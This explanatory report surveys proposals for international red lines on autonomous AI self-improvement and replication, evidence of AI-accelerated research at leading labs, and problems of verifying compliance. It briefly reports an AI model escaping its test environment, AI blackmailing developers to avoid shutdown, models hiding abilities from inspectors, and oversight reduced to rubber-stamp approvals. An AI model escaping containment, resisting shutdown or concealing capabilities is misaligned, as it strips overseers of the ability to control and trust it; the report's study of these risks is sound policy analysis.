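# International red lines on autonomous AI self-improvement and whether compliance can be verified

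## What self-improvement means and why states would want to limit it

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building their successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces today's debate back to that passage. Since 2024, when scientists meeting in Beijing raised the matter in a joint statement, researchers, campaign groups and, more cautiously, governments have called for international limits on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Such a limit is usually called a red line, meaning something that states agree AI systems or their developers must never do. Every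 version of the proposal raises the practical question of whether one country could tell if another was letting AI improve itself without human approval. The answer depends largely on which machines the work needs and where people still take part in it.

### The basic terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any input. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and is usually far cheaper than the first run. In one common form, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass a test, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Inference is running the trained model to get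 output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Hardware capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, gives a speculative figure of 10^27 FLOP for that model's training, roughly what the longer trend would predict. A single H100 at full speed would need about 32,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand would need 116 days, and longer in practice, because chips do not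 sustain their full rated speed throughout a training run. Work on that scale fills data centres, while post-training and small experiments need far less compute and are therefore much harder to find from outside.

AI progress depends on algorithms as well as chips. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of the compute used to train it and the "compute multipliers" that researchers have found. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much as twice as many chips, and it consists only of ideas and code. Automated research mainly adds to these multipliers.

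### One turn of the loop

The loop itself is ordinary AI research with the people taken out. In outline:

1. A model proposes a change, such as a new training method, a different mix of data or a faster way to run a calculation.
2. It writes the code for the change.
3. It runs an experiment, often on a much smaller model than the one it hopes to improve.
4. It compares the result with the old version, keeps what works and drops the rest.
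5. The accumulated improvements go into training a successor, which begins again at the first step and does the research better.

People largely no longer do the second step themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The third step is close behind, at least where someone has set the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic points out, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number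 itself.

It is less clear how well AI can choose what to try. In one project, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents designed every experiment and recovered 97% of the available performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path. A judging model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

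People still make the decisions around the loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and sorts the output of the company's coding agents among them. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Human approval therefore comes mostly at the start, when people choose the question, and at the end, when they decide whether to commit a large amount of compute to a successor. A laboratory that removed this approval could keep using the same buildings, chips and electricity, so outsiders might see little change.

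Self-improvement is different from autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without a person approving or helping. To replicate, the system must obtain its own weights, move them to a computer with suitable chips, and start running there. This involves no research, and the copy is no more capable than the original. Improvement can also happen without any copy leaving the developer's computers. In practice, though, replication can aid improvement, because more copies can do more research, and a system that had copied itself beyond its developer's reach could then improve itself there. Running many instances at once is not unusual in itself. OpenAI's researchers routinely run several agents in parallel, some of them started by other agents, on machines the company controls.

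### How far the automation has gone

By late 2026 the leading companies were publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their research, though they measured different things. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October OpenAI's agents finished unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, notes that the agents failed three quarters of the time at complex code for inference. They also needed more help with longer tasks. In the September data, more than half of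 the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic instead measures how much of its model research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) gives that figure as 26%.

Shares of tasks and code do not by themselves show that AI as a whole is improving faster. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in an interview published on November 29, 2026, and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The strength of that claim depends on the definition, since some companies use the term for any help that AI gives in improving models and others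 only for AI that does the work fully autonomously. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu was describing AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug the next models, and that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,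 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and says the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A bigger difficulty for readers is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

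If the doubling is real, Cotra argues, the effect on researchers must be larger than twofold. Capability is the product of training compute and compute multipliers, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two to four while compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three, so they have to grow three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three. Finding multipliers takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each, and labour must rise by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out and arrives at a roughly tenfold increase in labour. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the increase at about twelvefold, although such estimates by developers tend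 to run high. The equal weighting is an assumption, and a different one would change the answer considerably. But as long as experiments need chips, a shortage of chips slows the loop, which matters for any limit.

Commentators draw different conclusions from the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Salvaggio replies that the measured gains lie in tasks with automatically checkable answers, which is what recent post-training rewards. He cites an experiment in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents could build the experimental apparatus but did badly at the rest, persisting with approaches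 that had plainly failed. Both can be right, because a company may greatly speed up its checkable work while still choosing problems slowly. The evidence supports a partly automated loop, though not one that runs without people, and a probable but poorly bounded acceleration at one company.

### The case for a limit, and the doubts

The main worry is loss of control. Current models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic describes a future in which these faults become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people can no longer correct them. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown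 and mandatory safety rules.

A second worry is that legislatures, courts and safety research move at human speed. If AI development becomes limited only by chips and algorithms, they may be dealing with systems that developers have already replaced. A government that restrains only its own laboratories also risks letting another country take the lead, so a government persuaded of the danger still has reason to want a limit that binds others too.

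Skeptics point to the results so far. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that models have helped write their successors' code for years, and that attempts to have AI train better AI have produced minor improvements without big creative leaps. Much of the disagreement is about whether models will acquire research judgment, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, as they have other skills. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if they never do, because each researcher could direct far more work. It also acknowledges that speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

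Others doubt the motives of those giving the warnings. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who does not believe Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown is sincere and thinks a coordinated slowdown is impossible anyway. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before it made the proposal. A commercial motive is a fair reason to discount a company's own figures, but it does not settle whether the hazard exists.

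A limit would also have drawbacks. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, and points out that an automated AI researcher can work on safety as well as capabilities. Anthropic expects gains in science and healthcare. A ban on all AI assistance in AI research would sacrifice some of these benefits, including tools that might make AI safer. Most of the practical debate is therefore about where to set a limit and who should approve work beyond it.

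### Limit, verification and enforcement

Setting a limit, verifying compliance and enforcing the agreement are separate tasks that are easily confused. A limit defines what developers must not do. Verification means collecting evidence that gives one party good reason to believe another is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what the parties do when the evidence points to a breach. A clear limit is of little use if nobody can check compliance, and even good evidence of a breach may change nothing if no state is willing to act on it.

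Such a limit is hard to write even for one company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Within a week the share of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI could see this because it owned the chips. A treaty that restricted one class of model would face the same substitution, but states would not have the same view of each other's chips.

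Anthropic's experience suggests that even a numerical limit on self-improvement could be hard to verify. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR was invited to evaluate the company and had weeks of access, yet it could not determine whether the threshold had been crossed.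 Inspectors from a rival state would not have been invited, and the party they were inspecting might have good reason to mislead them.

Anthropic argues that verifying that everyone has paused would be hard, since even detecting a training run is difficult. Training runs use general-purpose equipment and are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company also thinks a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. No treaty yet obliges the leading laboratories or their governments to accept such terms.

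## What the international statements say

By November 2026, more than twenty governments had signed texts on controlling the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Those texts do not mention self-improvement, though some statements by scientists and campaign groups do. None of the government texts or other statements is legally binding.

### The scientists' dialogues

Later proposals borrow wording from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the second dialogue in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the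 best-known prize in computer science.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also applies to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained a successor without approval would cross the line even if its own weights never changed. The rule is strict and hard to test because it covers what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it.

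The scientists drew four more red lines, against AI that seeks power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceives people. The line on deception covers systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross another red line. It protects the other lines, because an inspector learns little from a test for self-improvement if the model can hide its abilities during the test.

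To enforce the lines, the scientists want governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a line. An international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The scientists do not describe international inspectors entering laboratories.

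They spoke only for themselves. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers said the officials expressed enthusiasm, but this did not commit China to anything.

The next dialogue, in Venice from September 6 to 8, 2024, dealt with enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) recounts that the scientists drafted a statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. The result, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), adds no red line. Its main contribution is a procedure by which developers would demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing:

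1. Experts and states set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability suggesting that a model may be close to a red line.
2. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer submits a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.
4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
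5. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

The reference to further training matters for self-improvement because a company can use a model in its own research long before it sells access to anyone. A check made only before deployment may therefore come too late. The Venice statement's opening summary calls for a safety case before deployment, while the fuller section also covers development and further training.

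Checks between states come last in the plan, and in 2024 the scientists still regarded them as a research problem. They proposed funds for research into verification methods that would protect confidential information, such as independent audits, software records of what a developer did, and mechanisms in AI chips. These might eventually let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who helped to convene the meeting, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements when making policy. At a further dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for verifiable global red lines on the behaviour of AI systems.

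### The Global Call and its list of examples

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call is four short paragraphs long and does not name any specific red lines. Its signatories urge governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They also want all providers of advanced AI to be accountable to shared thresholds.

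More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed the statement. The individuals include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that verifies the ban on chemical weapons. Senior employees of the companies that a red line would restrict also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as organisations, but no national government has signed.

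Self-improvement comes up only in the campaign's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). One of the organisers' examples of possible red lines there would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers attribute it to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the wording is looser than the Beijing version. The word "significantly" would permit small improvements, and the wording no longer requires human assistance, so a person could authorise the work and then let the system carry it out alone.

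The organisers also write that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines, that scientists and diplomats would have to define them, and that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's opinion. A signature on the call therefore does not show support for a ban on self-improvement. Some of the 300 signatories certainly do support one, since Bengio, Hinton and Yao took part in the Beijing dialogue.

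The FAQ is more specific than the call about how compliance would be checked. The organisers envisage a binding treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an impartial technical body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. This body would verify that systems "from any company or country" comply, which goes further than the audit of national regulations that the Beijing scientists proposed.

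After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries with officials, researchers and company staff. They report that the same six dangers came up every time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Self-improvement is not listed separately. A diplomat could treat it as a route to loss of control, but the workshops provide no evidence that governments were ready to single it out.

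### September 2026: one month, four appeals

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September such incidents were a common theme at the UN. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on September 7 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He considered AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to prevent a shutdown already "too powerful". *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits.

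A week later Türk made a second appeal, in an open letter to countries and AI developers, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He considered voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wrote that countries hosting frontier companies should make them report serious incidents, verify what their AI can do, and require checks on its effects on human rights. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition between them would not lower standards.

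Türk's position on self-improvement is known mainly through campaign groups that cite his letter. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, says he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect say he asked the companies themselves to limit it. In either version, he is the most senior official in these texts to address self-improvement directly. As High Commissioner, he can appeal to states and companies but cannot bind them.

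The governments' own text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on September 21. It lists leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as well as the President of the European Commission. The list stayed open, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By September 24, campaigners were citing more than 27 heads of state and government.

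The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

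This is the first text in the series in which serving heads of government connect verification with thresholds, but it commits them to very little. They do not say which capabilities would count, so self-improvement may or may not be among them. Under their proposal, crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, whereas the Beijing scientists wanted to ensure that no system ever crosses a line. And because the mandatory tests come before deployment, they would miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

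Three days later, the campaign groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked for much more. The central demand of their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) is to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". The signatories argue mainly that institutions already cannot keep up. They point out that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and say governments should use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party can verify.

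The 2026 signatories depart from the 2024 Beijing rule, which allows a system to improve itself if a person explicitly approves and assists. Under the 2026 limit, approval would not be enough while the work remained unsafe. A laboratory whose director approved every step would satisfy the Beijing rule but could still exceed the 2026 limit.

They also propose closer checks on the companies. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would need ways to respond to a crisis internationally, including by shutting systems down. But the statement gives no number or test for the threshold, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows how important one is. Twenty-two organisations and nine individuals had signed the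 statement by September 28, fewer than have backed the Global Call.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the 22, welcomed what the leaders had done but wanted them to do more. Brakel asked governments to invest in hardware verification, which could make a later agreement between the United States and China possible. He also welcomed proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site inspectors, but warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), his colleague Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in that week's UN speeches, but said the situation required practical solutions.

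### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on November 9, with about 50 people joining by video. They signed a declaration that the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the leaders in September, the governments signed alongside AI developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

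The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing non-sensitive findings. They also commit to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. They pledge to share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels.

Self-improvement does not appear in the text. The closest reference is to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The developers do commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This would be useful for a limit on self-improvement, because an automated research loop would run during those stages. However, the companies do not say what would oblige them to use the mechanisms. Their promise to support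 outside evaluation is even weaker, since it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

In the French and Dutch versions of the declaration, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification. The Canadian page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, and the Dutch version followed the next day. Most likely, the negotiators added verification late and Canada had posted an earlier draft.

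This makes little practical difference. The word appears only once in the Paris Call, in a sentence about areas of consensus, and is missing from one signatory's own copy. Anyone who cites the Paris Call as an agreement on verification is relying on that one word, because none of the commitments gives one country the right to check what happens in another.

The list of signatories also changed. Canada named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The Dutch list has nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the civil-society bodies and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, observes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports CeSIA's complaint that it cannot be enforced.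 CeSIA had campaigned for binding red lines for more than a year, so its disappointment is natural, but the text supports its complaint because it contains no penalty for a signatory that breaks a commitment.

| Text | Signatories | On self-improvement | On checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Scientists and governance experts | No copying or improvement without human approval and assistance | Registration; proof by developers; international audit of national rules |
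| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Scientists and governance experts | Refers back to the Beijing lines | Safety cases for national authorities; research on checks between states |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | 300+ people, 90+ organisations | Nothing in the call; one example in the FAQ | "Verifiable" in the call; an IAEA-style body in the FAQ |
| Türk's two appeals, September 2026 | UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | Limit it until research makes it safe, as campaign groups report | Independent verification; incident reports |
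| Leaders' call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, later more | Nothing | Testing before deployment; explore an institution to enable verification |
| *Statement on RSI 2026*, September 2026 | 22 organisations, 9 individuals | Limit it until it can be done safely | Independently verified threshold; auditors with real access |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies in the Dutch list | Nothing | Independent evaluation where appropriate; "verification" in two of three versions |

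### The United States and China

Türk said American and Chinese companies are at the forefront of AI, so a limit that left out both countries would not cover most of the work it was meant to restrain. Neither government signed the leaders' call in September or the Paris Call in November. France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign the September call either, but all three signed the Paris Call.

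US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions but did not sign the result. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, promising to follow standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, but their own government has made no matching promise to set such standards or oversee them.

Chinese institutions have been involved from the start, as hosts in Beijing and as signatories of the Global Call. The government's own position is less clear. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Its publication there suggests that the concern has reached senior levels, but the essay does not bind China to any limit or inspection.

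The United States and China have agreed on one restriction on AI. In 2024 their presidents accepted that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That rule covers how each state uses AI and does not restrict research. According to the Global Call's organisers, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails when they met in 2026. The organisers also list Vice President Vance and Premier Li Qiang among the politicians who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. The organisers are campaigners and have an interest in reading such remarks generously. Discussing guardrails falls well short of agreeing to a rule on self-improvement, and even further short of letting the other side check compliance.

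The UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto, met to discuss AI on September 23. The Paris signatories later listed the meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for cooperation, along with the voluntary commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They did not mention any decision by the Council.

The Global Call's organisers answer that large powers need not join first. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which smaller states achieved even though the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those treaties set a standard for the countries that accepted them but did not restrict the arsenals of those that stayed out. In the case of self-improvement, the leading laboratories do their research in the countries that have stayed out.

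### The end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers chose 2026 partly because of expert predictions, in a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, that AI could become able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. An agreement reached after that point would have to control copies already in circulation.

The organisers set an easier target in their FAQ than the call does. The call's signatories want a working agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. In the FAQ, the organisers would accept either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement from willing states that launches treaty negotiations. Before that, they hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a list of clear and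 verifiable ones.

With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have not met the call's demand. No international agreement sets a red line on self-improvement, let alone one with inspectors and penalties. The leaders' call comes nearest to the easier target, because a group of willing states issued a joint statement about thresholds and verification, but they committed only to exploring an institution. The organisers evidently did not think this was enough, since three days later they urged the same governments to open negotiations "now". The Paris signatories did not open negotiations in November either.

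The United Kingdom may make the next attempt. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

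## Turning the red line into a rule that can be checked

In their 2024 statement, the IDAIS scientists in Beijing called for methods of testing the red lines to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of AI systems crossing them, but they left the details of measurement for later. By August 2026 nobody had agreed on such a method for self-improvement. That month the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, began a project to develop one, with an initial grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as its partner. The launch notice, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely, act together or pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, asks how to tell routine AI development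 from recursive self-improvement, which the existing wording of the red line does not settle.

### The wording of the Beijing rule

The Beijing rule prohibits AI systems from being able to "copy or improve" themselves without a person's explicit approval and assistance. A developer could therefore breach the rule merely because its model had this ability, even if its records showed no sign that the model had used it.

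However, "able" can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the model must lack the skill, so that it would fail even with suitable chips and no supervision. On the looser one, the model may have the skill as long as something outside it prevents it from acting alone, such as a system that requires a person to enter a key before a training run starts. An inspector would test the model in the first case and the controls in the second. The looser reading is of little use for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights decides which controls to keep.

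"Copy or improve" covers two acts that need different checks. An inspector can recognise a copy by comparing weights, but can only judge an improvement against some test. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, proposes that a good red line should be clearly defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. Its examples include self-replication but not self-improvement. A rule against copying also has to define which copies count, since companies routinely start extra instances of a model when demand rises. The drafters presumably meant copies on machines that the developer had not assigned to the model.

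A clear definition does not guarantee a good test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks self-improvement as an established risk but puts autonomous replication among its research categories, which cover risks it understands less well or cannot yet evaluate properly.

The rule also covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which is hard to judge because a successor may be better at programming and worse at writing. A treaty would have to specify the tests and how close scores must be to count as similar. A small, specialised model that only designed better training methods might fall below any such threshold and still speed up AI self-improvement.

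The requirement for human approval and assistance is the vaguest part. A person could approve one change, one training run or a year's research programme, and the scientists do not say which they mean or how much assistance is enough. A research director who signs a plan and provides the chips has arguably given both approval and assistance. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes closed-door talks among 76 experts in London in December 2025, part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable. Participants expected governments and companies to plead national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

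The version in the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* adds "significantly", which exempts trivial improvements. But small gains compound, so fifteen successive gains of 5% slightly more than double the starting value. The rule would therefore need to specify a period over which inspectors measure the total gain. The FAQ version also drops "assistance", which at least makes the rule easier to check, because authorisation leaves a document, whereas inspectors would have to judge how much a person assisted.

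The third change is that the organisers left out the sentence about new systems, so their example covers only AI systems that improve "themselves". Read literally, it would not apply to a model that trained a separate, better one. Companies largely build each generation as a separate model, so this omission may matter more than the other two changes.

### Four kinds of rule

Drafters could avoid some of these problems by first deciding what inspectors should observe. An ability rule limits what a model can do. An activity rule limits how people and models work, for instance by forbidding a training loop that no person approves. A compute rule limits how much computing power the work uses, and a pace rule limits how fast capabilities rise.

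Inspectors would check a rule limiting models' abilities by testing the models. Tests can reveal a danger before anything has happened, and the same tests work on a company's private model and on one that anyone can download. But the rule forbids a capable model even if people supervise everything it does, so safety researchers couldn't use it either.

Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed an ability threshold, even after a dramatic incident like the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes the dispute over whether OpenAI had reached "Critical", the higher of its two risk levels for hacking. The company had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, at the lower level. One suggestion was that the threshold might apply only if a model exploited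 a more severe kind of flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Self-improvement would be even harder to judge because it may not produce a single event as definite as a break-in.

An activity rule most directly addresses the worry about losing control, and it still allows supervised automation. To check compliance, inspectors would need logs, records of who can start what, and interviews with staff. They would see almost nothing from outside the building. Approval can also become a formality. If agents propose two hundred experiments a day and someone approves each one without reviewing it, the records will still show full compliance.

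The Athens participants discussed one precise activity rule, a ban on AI that updates its own weights in real time and on "online learning", in which a model keeps learning while in use. The ban had notable support but no consensus. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights taken on two dates. But the ban would miss the most likely form of the self-improvement loop, in which a model trains a separate successor without changing its own weights.

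A Chinese proposal replaces the single line with a scale. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article whose title means "When AI starts building itself", sorts AI research into five levels:

1. Routine help with research needs no extra restrictions.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation, with saved logs.
3. AI that forms its own hypotheses or changes a model's structure faces limits on resources and permissions, and outsiders must test it.
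4. AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not take place unsupervised, and every experiment needs the strictest safeguards and a joint international evaluation.

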